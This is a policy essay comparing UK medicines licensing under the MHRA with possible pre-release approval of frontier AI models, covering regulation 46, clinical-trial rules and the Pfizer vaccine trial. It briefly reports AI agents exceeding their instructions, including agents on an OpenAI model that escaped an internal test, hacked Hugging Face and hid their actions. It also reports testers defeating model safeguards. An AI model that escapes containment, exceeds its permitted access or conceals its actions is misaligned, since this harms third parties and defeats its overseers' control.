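# MHRA marketing authorisation as a model for approving frontier AI releases

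## Medicines licensing in the UK and the lack of an equivalent for frontier AI

In the United Kingdom, a company may not sell a medicine until the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has examined the evidence for it and granted a licence, called a marketing authorisation. The MHRA continues to monitor the medicine once patients are taking it. Requiring approval before sale is called pre-clearance. The UK has no such requirement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers decide when to release them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many of these models before release, but only by agreement with the developers, and it has no power to stop a release.

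British politicians and officials compared the regulation of medicines and frontier AI several times in 2026, usually in a sentence or two. Judging whether the comparison holds requires knowing what the medicines regime consists of and how Britain came to have it.

### How Britain came to license medicines

Thalidomide was a sedative from the West German company Chemie Grünenthal. The Distillers Company sold it in Britain from 1958 and promoted it as safe, and pregnant women took it for nausea. In late 1961, after doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, Distillers withdrew it. By the usual estimate, the drug had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Distillers had not had to pass a licensing check before selling it. Outside a few classes of product, such as vaccines and antibiotics, a British manufacturer could put a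 new drug on sale without showing its test results to anyone.

In 1963 ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs under the physician Sir Derrick Dunlop, but gave it no legal powers. The industry's trade associations promised that their members would submit new drugs to the committee and would not begin clinical trials or sales against its advice. This voluntary arrangement ran from 1964 until 1971, when the licensing provisions of the Medicines Act 1968 came into force and made licences compulsory. Dunlop's committee had looked at safety, but the new licensing body also had to consider quality and efficacy. Products already on the market received "licences of right" without assessment, and reviewing that backlog took until well into the 1980s.

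For about seven years, Britain reviewed medicines before release under a voluntary scheme, which it then replaced with a statutory one. A voluntary scheme covers only the firms that agree to it, and those firms can stop complying whenever they choose.

Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, which replaced most of the Medicines Act 1968, the licensing authority is the Health Secretary and, for Northern Ireland, its Department of Health. In practice the MHRA, an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, acts for them, and a minister answers to Parliament for the result. MHRA staff assess applications, inspect factories, and grant, refuse, suspend or revoke licences. The Commission on Human Medicines (CHM), a committee of outside experts, advises but does not decide. The MHRA must consult the CHM before it refuses an application on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy.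 Before a final decision, the company can put its case to the commission, whose experts are separate from the officials proposing to refuse.

### Frontier models and the AI Security Institute

A company applies to the MHRA to market a medicine for a stated purpose, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. A frontier model has no single purpose and can write software, summarise contracts, plan an experiment or look for security flaws in a bank's computer systems. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Most of these models come from companies in the United States and China.

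The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes it as the world's first state-sponsored organisation for advanced AI safety, whose main task is to test new models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to a statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Its budget is £80m a year, which the head of MI6 compared with more than £2tn of annual AI spending worldwide (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

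AISI's staff run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks. They also attack the safeguards (refusal training, filters, limits on access) that developers add to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

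The developer decides what to do about a result like that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

The first of those has already gone wrong at least once. In 2024 another Commons committee reported that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, this was contrary to an agreement reached at the AI safety summit in November 2023. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The effort succeeded, and AISI was by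 then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. Still, a regulator whose approval is required by law does not have to negotiate for access. A drug company that withholds its data from the MHRA, for example, does not get a licence.

AISI looks much more like Dunlop's committee than the MHRA, but it is weaker than the committee in one respect. Drug companies had promised not to sell a drug if the committee advised against it, whereas the cooperation that MPs described in *Guardrails for growth* includes no such promise.

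### Medicine or internet? The exchange of February 2026

On 25 February 2026 Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. The committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records the session. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked a series of narrower questions before reaching the comparison with medicines, and their answers matter as much as the comparison itself.

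She first asked how the UK manages risk "upstream", while developers are still designing a system, because several witnesses had told the committee that this was the best stage to prevent harm. Narayan preferred to start from particular harms, and said that data protection, equality and human rights law apply to AI just as they do to any older statistical method. When asked whether a system must meet any mandatory conditions before deployment, he had no single answer for all the regimes, but he named one special case, the ability to create child sexual abuse material, for which developers face a distinct criminal liability. She then asked which regulators could block a system. He pointed to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions about people, and said that most other regulators check compliance afterwards.

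Neither of his examples is a power to hold back a model. The criminal liability is a threat of punishment. The conditions on automated decisions apply to the organisation that uses the software, such as a lender, which judges for itself beforehand whether it meets them.

Chakrabarti argued that AI, like other potent technologies, can do great good or great harm. The state insists on approving medicines in advance, but for AI, she said, "there is not really a prior approval regime in this country, is there?"

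Narayan did not claim that the UK had an equivalent for frontier AI. He replied that AI is a general-purpose way of analysing large volumes of data, "much more similar to, say, the internet" than to medicine, so it makes sense for existing regulators to enforce their own rules after release, each for its own kind of harm. Britain had added AISI, which works with developers to assess models and reduce risks before release. He called the combination an appropriate starting position.

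The MHRA decides whether a medicine's expected benefits outweigh its risks for a stated condition and group of patients, known as its indication, not whether the molecule is acceptable in general. A general-purpose model has no indication, so it is not obvious what an authority would be approving. Many harms depend on who uses a model and for what, and a financial or medical regulator may be better placed to judge those than a central licensing body.

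The comparison doesn't hold at the point of release, however. Unlike the internet, a frontier model has a developer, a release date and a period beforehand in which outsiders can test it. Half of Narayan's own defence of the British approach relied on AISI's testing during that period. He and Chakrabarti both wanted someone to examine models before release, but they disagreed about whether the examiner should be able to refuse approval.

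Enforcement after release also works only if the harm can be undone or at least stopped, and if there is someone within reach to enforce against. Narayan took both conditions for granted, but they are doubtful for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall copies once they are circulating, and may be in China.

Later in the session Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, raised AISI's December 2025 report, in which testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tested. She asked whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan said that the institute's access to models before deployment was unparalleled in the world and that he had seen no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review. His argument was fair as long as that access was secure, but by October he was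 reporting on the effort to keep it.

### Where UK policy stands

Before taking office in 2024, Labour promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that year's King's Speech contained a similar commitment. According to Rough, no bill had followed by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

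Pressure grew over the summer of 2026 as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond their instructions in several well-publicised incidents. Rough describes one in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test, got onto the internet, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. This case is awkward for the medicines model because a ban on supply takes effect when a product goes on sale, and the harm happened during the developer's own testing. Medicines law covers that earlier stage by requiring separate approval for clinical trials, so marketing authorisation is only part of the control even for drugs.

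*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for the rest. The committee wanted responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent harm, and complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Its proposals include a section on prior approval for high-risk activities. An "activity" is narrower than a model, and closer to a medicine's indication. The committee's main examples were specific uses: profiling prisoners, flagging workers for discipline, and scanning faces in public places. Approval of uses would cover a prison service buying a risk-scoring tool. It would do less about a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network, because the attacker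 would not apply for approval.

In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government had the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". The plans he announced on 12 October were mostly defensive. Departments would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, after two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 of them across 18 departments. Officials would prepare a response to serious incidents involving AI agents. The government would also explore ways to verify developers' claims and consider how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water.

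In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan offered the companies only advice on release: "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Under a pre-clearance rule, adequate control of the risks would be a condition of sale, and somebody other than the company would decide whether the company had met it.

A week later, on 19 October, the government went further and tabled an amendment to the Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, gave the fullest account of what it would allow in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith wrote that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, to test their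 systems and to make developers run tests, with sanctions for those who refuse. Smith also objected that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving almost no time for scrutiny.

If that reading is right, the clause would give the state a legal right to inspect, which AISI lacks. It would reach developers through their customers, since a developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier when an energy company or a data centre relies on its model. This would still not be a marketing authorisation. Nothing in Smith's account suggests that a developer would need permission before releasing anything.

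Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in mid-October, hearing first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. Two of them together cover roughly what a marketing authorisation does for medicines. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release ("Pre-release safety evidence"), and no authority can restrict or halt deployment ("Power to stop"). In medicines licensing, the evidence requirement and the power to refuse depend on each other. Companies compile a dossier of evidence because the MHRA can refuse authorisation, and the MHRA relies on that dossier to defend a refusal.

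Medicines law also has counterparts to several of the other measures the committee wanted: definitions of acceptable harm, independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and controls on what developers do with a model before release. It has no close counterpart to the safeguards the committee wanted for releasing open-weight models, which cannot be recalled the way a manufacturer can recall a bad batch of tablets.

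However, the MPs proposed five approaches to be used together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They did not ask for a copy of the medicines regime, and a duty to prevent harm can exist without an approval step. For example, employers have a duty to prevent harm to their workers but do not need a licence to open an office.

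Ministers normally have two months to answer a select committee, which would put a formal reply in January 2027, but they have already indicated their direction. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from AISI, whose leaders believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the four principles he then set out: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and AI for good. The verifiers might work inside the companies. Burnham presented these plans as the start of a conversation leading into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not give anyone the power to refuse a release.

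On 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing before release to become the norm, citing aviation and pharmaceuticals as precedents. Business Quarter reported that her call covered open-weight models. The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making this a legal duty, arguing that no single country could pass such a law and that one that tried might lose access to the frontier models altogether. According to Constantin, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the UK created a regulator. Byrne responds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

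Reynolds's objection deserves more weight than the internet comparison. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer, and it needs frontier models to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers will use such models to exploit. Companies do hold some models back. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the United States, or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. But the EU's AI law does not make developers wait for approval either, so those figures are little help in estimating how many releases pre-clearance would delay or prevent. Britain is also a modest market for medicines and buys many of them from foreign companies, which apply for licences because they want to sell here. Whether AI developers would do the same probably depends on how much work an application involved, how long it took, and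 whether the MHRA's counterpart could rely on testing done elsewhere.

The UK has developed its medicines licensing regime over more than fifty years. It combines a ban on unauthorised supply, a standard of evidence, deadlines, emergency routes, reliance on foreign regulators, and control after approval. These parts were developed for products that can harm the body. It is unclear which of them would still work for a frontier model, whose dangers lie in what it can do or help someone else do.

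## The ban on supply before authorisation and its exceptions

Regulation 46 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* bans the supply of unauthorised medicines. Other parts of the regulations define which products count as medicines and when someone may supply one without a licence.

### What regulation 46 forbids

Nobody may sell or supply an unauthorised medicine, or offer to do so. The rule applies to everyone involved in the sale, including manufacturers, wholesalers and online sellers. An offer breaks the rule even if nobody buys, and "supply" includes giving the medicine away.

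Regulation 46 also forbids supplying a medicine outside the terms of its licence. Those terms include the strength of a tablet and whether patients need a prescription. They also state the conditions the medicine is licensed for, although doctors may prescribe it for others on their own responsibility.

People earlier in the supply chain can also commit an offence. Nobody may possess an unauthorised medicine if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that someone intends to sell or supply it to another person in the UK or the European Economic Area (EEA). Similar conditions apply to making the medicine or arranging for someone else to make or sell it. A person who keeps an unauthorised medicine for their own use does not break these rules.

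A medicine is unauthorised if it has no valid authorisation in force in the country where the seller intends to sell it. Most products need a UK marketing authorisation, though homeopathic products and traditional herbal remedies have lighter registration schemes. A foreign licence does not lift the ban. EU licences used to count in Northern Ireland, but *The Human Medicines (Amendments relating to the Windsor Framework) Regulations 2024* removed them from regulation 46 on 1 January 2025.

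Breaking regulation 46 is a crime. The penalty is a fine in the lower courts, and a fine, up to two years in prison, or both in the higher courts. Prosecutors only have to show that somebody sold the medicine while no authorisation was in force, not that it hurt anyone or was likely to.

### How a product comes under the regime

Regulation 2 of the Human Medicines Regulations defines a "medicinal product" as one that meets either of two tests. The presentation test covers any substance presented as preventing or treating disease. The function test covers any substance that people may take to change how the body works, through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action, or to make a medical diagnosis.

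The presentation test allows the MHRA to act on a seller's claims alone. In *A guide to what is a medicinal product* (2025), the agency explains that product names, customer testimonials and social media posts can count as claims. For example, a company may generally sell a nicotine product as an alternative to cigarettes without a medicines licence, but needs one to sell the same product as a treatment for nicotine addiction.

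The function test requires a real effect on the body, so the MHRA will not classify a product as a medicine solely because it may be unsafe. The MHRA's guide cites a European court ruling that substances are not medicines if people take them only to become intoxicated and they harm health without any benefit; other laws cover those substances.

Some products are hard to classify, such as a food supplement that seems to promise a cure. Part 9 of the Human Medicines Regulations sets out how the MHRA decides these borderline cases. The MHRA sends the seller a provisional decision with its reasons. The seller then has four weeks to ask for a review and at least six weeks to submit written arguments, or can ask for a hearing instead. A panel of at least two reviewers advises the MHRA, which makes the final decision and must give reasons if it rejects the panel's advice. It can then order the seller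 to stop selling the product until it has a licence, and defying that order is a separate offence with the same maximum penalty. The MHRA can skip the procedure where, for example, it identifies a risk to public health.

### Clinical trials and "specials"

A ban with no exceptions would prevent companies from gathering the evidence they need for a licence. Regulation 46 therefore exempts medicines supplied for a clinical trial, but the trial needs its own permission. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, nobody may start or conduct a trial without both authorisation and an ethics committee's favourable opinion. Nobody may advertise for participants without that opinion. A drug company therefore needs permission before it tests a medicine on people, often years before it applies to sell it.

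Revised trial rules took effect on 28 April 2026. The law firm Jones Day explains in *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026) that the MHRA and the ethics committee must now by law review an application together and issue a single decision. They have seven days to check that the application is valid, and should normally decide within 30 days after that. If they ask for more information, the company has 60 days to respond. The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics review, reports in *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* that the combined process takes 41 days on average.

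Some lower-risk trials qualify for a faster check, in which the MHRA has 14 days to authorise the trial or object. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, a trial can qualify if, for example, the MHRA approved a closely similar one within the previous two years. Trials that give a medicine to humans for the first time or involve children or pregnant women never qualify. A trial on the faster route still cannot begin until the ethics committee has agreed.

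The other main exception is for "specials", unlicensed medicines that a manufacturer makes or imports for an individual patient. A child who cannot swallow tablets might need a liquid version that no company has licensed. Regulation 167 of the Human Medicines Regulations requires a doctor or other qualified prescriber to specify the product for a patient under their direct care who has special needs. The order must also be unsolicited, which stops manufacturers from seeking orders for unlicensed products.

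In *Supply unlicensed medicinal products (specials)*, the MHRA says that the need for an unlicensed medicine must be clinical and that the prescriber judges it. The agency's inspectors rejected cost, convenience and longer shelf life as reasons for using a special in *Supply of unlicensed medicines when an equivalent licensed product becomes available* (2015). Importers must notify the MHRA before importing an unlicensed medicine, and it may object. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service warns that the lack of an objection does not mean the MHRA has approved the medicine.

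Part 10 of the Human Medicines Regulations contains several narrower exceptions, including an early access scheme and regulation 174, which allows temporary supply in response to threats such as a pandemic.

### Which models would need approval

Whether a product is legally a medicine depends on what it is for, or what its seller says it is for. Neither test works well for a frontier model, which has no single purpose and would be regulated because of the harm it might do. Potential harm alone does not make a product a medicine, but an AI regime would have to treat it as sufficient reason to require approval. A model that could help someone break into a hospital's network would need approval because of that ability, even if its developer sold it for drafting emails.

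The natural counterpart of the function test is therefore a list of dangerous capabilities, with a level for each above which a developer must apply for authorisation. But nobody knows whether a model has reached that level until someone has tested it, and without outside checks the developer would run the tests that decide whether it has to apply. The result of a capability evaluation also depends on the tools testers give the model and how hard they try, whereas two laboratories should find the same amount of active ingredient in a tablet.

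Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to produce the same abilities with less compute. A model can also become more capable after training, when someone connects it to better tools or lets it work on a problem for longer.

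A two-stage threshold would probably work better than either measure alone. Developers using more than a certain amount of compute would have to notify the authority and submit their models for testing, and whether a model needed approval would depend on the results. The authority would also need a power to call in smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. The borderline procedure is a reasonable starting point for this power, but giving a developer six weeks to argue its case makes little sense if the model is already in use and can do serious damage, so the MHRA's power to skip the procedure would matter much more for AI than for food supplements.

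The presentation test could also be useful, because it would let the authority require an application from a developer that advertised its model as an expert at breaking into computer systems. Developers could avoid this by not advertising such abilities, although many publish test scores to attract customers.

Narayan's comparison with the internet raised the problem of what an authority would approve if a model has no indication. Regulation 46's ban on supply outside the licence terms suggests a partial answer. The authority could approve a particular version of a model together with the conditions under which the developer supplies it. The licence might, for example, require certain filters to be running or restrict the model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity the developer has checked. Supplying the model without the required filters would then be an offence. Users would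 still bring purposes that nobody had assessed, but the authority would at least have examined the product they were getting.

Medicines law also gives a licence holder a defence when a contract manufacturer departs from the licence terms, provided the holder passed those terms on and could not have known about the breach with reasonable care. An AI developer could have a similar defence if a cloud company hosting its model switched off a required filter.

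### Internal use before release

An AI rule copied from regulation 46 would not have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped to hack Hugging Face, because a developer does not supply a model to anyone when its own engineers use it. Internal testing is more like a clinical trial than a sale, since in both testing and trials a company exposes people to a product before the evidence about it is complete.

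However, trial participants have consented to take part and doctors monitor them, whereas Hugging Face had not consented to anything. Consent is part of what justifies the risk of a clinical trial, and the outsiders whom an escaped agent might harm have not given it, which strengthens the case for requiring permission.

The practical problem is deciding when a model's "trial" begins. A drug trial begins with the first dose, but a developer may save many versions of a model during training, and its engineers can start using one to write code the same day. If each version had to wait 30 days for a review, research would largely stop.

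Approving a plan would be more workable. Permission for a drug trial covers a protocol that lets researchers treat many patients within set limits. They need fresh approval for changes likely to substantially affect participants' safety. A developer could likewise get permission for a programme of internal use that sets out which systems its agents could reach, who would monitor them and when staff would have to shut them down. Connecting a new model to the open internet for the first time would need separate approval. Developers could run tests on an isolated computer without permission, much as chemists need no trial approval to study a new molecule in a test tube. The OpenAI case shows that this exemption is safe only if the isolation holds.

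The comparison between medicines and AI is weaker when the faster route for lower-risk trials is applied to routine model updates. A company can rely on an earlier UK trial only if it is testing a medicine made by the same process, for the same indication and at no higher a dose, so the earlier safety results probably still apply. A new model trained in much the same way as its predecessor may have abilities that the predecessor lacked, so similar training is poor evidence of similar risk.

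Most frontier models are also developed in the United States, where a British authority could not require permission for internal use. The MHRA does not authorise American drug trials either, but it has some influence over companies that later apply to it. Since April 2026, a company that fails to register a UK trial or publish a summary of its results has generally committed an offence. Jones Day notes that the MHRA will consider outstanding failures when it assesses the company's later applications. An AI authority could similarly ask how a developer had used a model internally before deciding whether to allow its release.

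The MHRA also enforces the trial rules fairly gently. According to *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions*, it first tries to get companies to comply, can then issue infringement notices, and prosecutes only as a last resort. That makes sense when a company has kept poor records, but it would be much too slow for an AI agent already loose on the internet.

### Exceptions for evaluators and defenders

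A developer that gave AISI a model to test would be supplying an unapproved model, so any ban would need an exception for official evaluators, and probably for independent researchers whom the authority trusted. Security teams also have a good claim to an exception, since defenders benefit from having a new model before attackers do.

The rules for specials are a sensible template. A named organisation would request the model for a stated task that no approved model could do, and a named person would be responsible for how it was used. The MHRA's refusal to accept cost or convenience as a reason would be worth copying, because most companies could think of some security benefit from getting the newest model early. The requirement for an unsolicited order would also be worth copying, because a developer that invited hundreds of customers to join a "trusted access" programme would effectively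 have released the model.

A special is tolerable partly because it can normally harm only the patient who takes it, whereas a single copy of a powerful model, stolen from a careless security company, could harm a great many people. The exception for AI models should therefore depend at least as much on how well the recipient can protect the model as on how badly the recipient needs it.

### Suppliers abroad and open weights

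Foreign websites already post unlicensed medicines to British customers, but customs officers can open the parcels, whereas the output of a model running in another country arrives as ordinary internet traffic. A ban would still be enforceable against the largest American developers, which have offices in London and many British business customers. It would be much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the UK, because the threat of two years in prison would do little to deter people who never come here. The authority could ask app stores, payment companies and internet providers to cut such a company off, but determined users would get round the block with software that disguises their location.

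Keeping a dangerous medicine off the British market protects British patients because a medicine harms the people who take it. But even a better-enforced ban on a model would not protect a British hospital from an attacker who uses that model in another country. The ban might even leave the hospital worse off, if its own security team could not use the model to find weaknesses first. For this kind of harm, the ban would help mainly by giving developers a reason to improve a model's safeguards everywhere, which would work only if they wanted access to British customers enough to make the changes.

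For the same reason, one of regulation 46's exemptions should not carry over to AI models. It lifts the bans on sale and supply for medicines sold to people outside the UK and the EEA. A model supplied from Britain to customers abroad could still be used against British targets, so exports would need approval too.

Open-weight models are an even harder case. Publishing the weights would count as supply, whether or not the developer charged for them. A British cloud company that offered the model to its customers would also be supplying it. The authority could therefore keep an unapproved model out of most legitimate British businesses, even if its developer was in China.

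Under the possession offence, if someone holds an unauthorised medicine that they know is meant for another person, the court presumes they knew that person was in the UK or the EEA. The accused can offer evidence to the contrary, which the prosecution must then disprove. A similar rule might help against people who redistribute a banned model, because it would make it harder for them to plead ignorance of where the downloaders lived.

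None of this would stop someone who downloaded the weights for their own use, which would not be an offence under regulation 46. An attacker is quite likely to be such a person. Parliament could ban private possession, but that would threaten students and hobbyists with prosecution, while attackers would already be committing more serious crimes. For an open-weight model, the ban is therefore mainly effective before publication, and only if British law can reach the developer.

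### Who bears the burden of proof and the cost of delay

Companies can sell most products in Britain without prior approval. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require a new bookcase, for example, to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and local officials can act if it is not. But they have to discover the problem first, and customers keep buying the bookcase in the meantime.

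Regulation 46 reverses this. If the MHRA has too little evidence to judge a medicine, or has not yet looked at it, the medicine stays off the market. The company must therefore produce and pay for the evidence, and it loses sales while it does so. This arrangement makes sense because the company knows the product best and expects to profit from it. A regulator that had to prove harm would also usually have to wait until some patients had been harmed.

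Frontier models can currently be released generally without prior authorisation, so if AISI runs out of time to test a model, the developer can still release it. Under a default ban, unfinished testing would count against release.

However, delay also harms people other than the applicant. Patients wait for medicines, and security teams would wait for models that could help them. A frontier model may also stay ahead of its competitors for only a few months, while a drug patent lasts 20 years, so a delay that would barely affect a drug company could use up much of a model's commercial life. An authority with too few staff could also block a release by failing to reach a decision.

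The import rules for specials suggest a milder arrangement. A developer would notify the authority and could release the model after a fixed period unless the authority objected. Officials would have to act within that period, and if they were short of staff, some models would be released unexamined. That might be acceptable for a minor update to an approved model. But if a developer's own tests showed that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, a default ban would be much safer.

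## What an applicant must prove about a medicine

Regulation 58 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* sets out the points on which a company must satisfy the licensing authority to get permission to sell a medicine.

### The legal test

The company must have "established the therapeutic efficacy" of the medicine by showing that it works for the condition it is meant to treat. The medicine's "positive therapeutic effects" must outweigh "the risks to the health of patients or of the public". Its composition must match the description in the application. The application must be complete, including evidence of how the company makes the medicine and keeps its quality constant.

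Under regulation 58, safety is one side of the benefit-risk balance, so a medicine does not have to be safe in itself, although people usually shorten the requirements to safety, quality and efficacy. A cancer drug that damages the immune system can pass if it keeps patients alive for longer, whereas a headache pill with the same side effect would fail. A harmless pill also fails if the company cannot show that it works.

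The applicant does not generally have to prove that the medicine is better than existing treatments or worth its price. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decides separately whether the NHS should pay for the medicine.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for these conditions. The authority may grant the licence only if it "thinks" the company has met them, so the decision is a judgement. Most of the work is producing evidence good enough to base that judgement on.

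### Laboratory and animal studies

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine is a convenient example because the MHRA published its assessment in detail. The UK first authorised the vaccine for temporary supply, which has a different legal test from an ordinary licence, but the MHRA examined the same kinds of evidence.

The Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine carries genetic instructions for making the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. According to MHRA's *Summary of the Public Assessment Report for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech* (2020), researchers first confirmed that cells in a dish would make the protein. They then injected groups of eight mice with different doses and found that higher doses produced more antibodies. When they exposed monkeys to the virus, they found viral genetic material in lung fluid from the unvaccinated monkeys but not from the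 vaccinated ones. However, none of the monkeys showed outward signs of illness, so researchers could learn little from the experiment about how well the vaccine would prevent symptoms in people.

Other studies tested for harm. In one, rats received three weekly injections of the full human dose, although a rat weighs only a few hundred grams. Some had swelling at the injection site and a slight rise in temperature, but all survived.

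Animal studies can show that a drug is poisonous or damages organs before any person takes it, and they help researchers choose the first human dose. But animals sometimes react differently from people. In 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London suffered organ failure after their first dose of TGN1412, an experimental antibody. They had received one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in animals.

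Missing evidence can also limit what the regulator allows. The companies had not finished studying the vaccine's effects on fertility and pregnancy in rats, so the MHRA advised health workers to rule out pregnancy before vaccination. It said it gave this advice because it lacked data, not because it had found a problem.

### The three phases of human trials

Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen healthy volunteers and aim to find a dose that people can tolerate. *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes an early trial of two Pfizer-BioNTech candidates in 195 people. Researchers divided them into 13 groups of 15, and in each group 12 people received a vaccine and three received a placebo. The candidates produced similar antibody levels, but BNT162b2 caused fewer reactions, especially in older people, and the companies chose it for further testing.

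Groups this small reveal only common reactions. If a side effect affects one person in 100, the chance of seeing at least one case among 12 people is about 11%.

In phase 2, researchers typically give the drug to a few hundred people to compare doses and look for early signs that it works. They often measure a stand-in, such as antibody levels or tumour size, for the result they care about. Researchers can measure stand-ins sooner, but a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

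Phase 3 trials test whether a medicine has its intended effect, usually by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases 2 and 3 in one very large trial.

### The main Pfizer-BioNTech trial

Between July and November 2020, the investigators randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over, at 152 sites in six countries, to two groups. One group was to receive two injections of the vaccine, 21 days apart, and the other two injections of salt water on the same schedule. Randomisation made the groups alike in age, health and exposure to the virus, apart from differences due to chance. The staff who assessed participants' reactions did not know which injection each person had received.

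The investigators had also defined a case in advance as at least one symptom from a fixed list plus a positive laboratory test. For the main result they counted only cases that began at least seven days after the second dose, in people with no sign of earlier infection.

| | Vaccine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People who received an injection | 21,720 | 21,728 |
| People at risk in the main analysis | 17,411 | 17,511 |
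| Total time at risk, in person-years | 2,214 | 2,222 |
| Cases of COVID-19 | 8 | 162 |
| Cases per 1,000 person-years | 3.61 | 72.91 |

A person-year is one person followed for a year, or six people followed for two months each. Efficacy is the proportion by which the vaccine reduced the rate of illness:

Efficacy = 100 × (1 − 3.61 ÷ 72.91) ≈ 95%

About one in 2,200 vaccinated people, not 5% of them, fell ill during the period counted, compared with one in 108 in the placebo group. Allowing for chance, the true efficacy probably lay between 90.3% and 97.6%. The investigators had set a much lower bar for success, a probability of more than 98.6% that efficacy exceeded 30%.

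The measured efficacy depended heavily on which cases were counted. Between the first and second doses, 39 people in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group caught COVID-19, an efficacy of only 52%. Investigators fix the counting period beforehand because a company that chose it after seeing the results could make a product look much better than it was.

Even a trial of this size provided little evidence about some groups. Among people aged 75 or over, five who received the placebo became cases and none who received the vaccine did. That gives an efficacy of 100%, but the margin of error ran from below zero to 100%. The case for vaccinating the very old therefore relied partly on the results in younger people.

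The placebo group was just as useful for judging side effects. After the second dose, 59% of people aged 16 to 55 who got the vaccine reported fatigue, but so did 23% of those who got salt water. Without that comparison, doctors might have attributed all the fatigue to the vaccine.

Rare harms were harder to find. The main safety analysis covered about 19,000 people in each group, and investigators had followed half of them for at least two months after the second dose. The investigators had roughly an 83% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that struck one person in 10,000, but only about a 17% chance for one that struck one in 100,000. A single case would not have shown that the vaccine was the cause. The update log of *Regulatory approval of Pfizer BioNTech vaccine for COVID-19* records that the MHRA later added a warning about myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle.

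When regulators first authorised the BNT162b2 Covid-19 vaccine, nobody knew how long its protection would last. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that there were then no data beyond two months after vaccination. The investigators had planned to follow the vaccine and placebo groups for two years, but once they knew that the vaccine worked, they could hardly withhold it from the placebo group for that long.

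### How the MHRA checks the evidence

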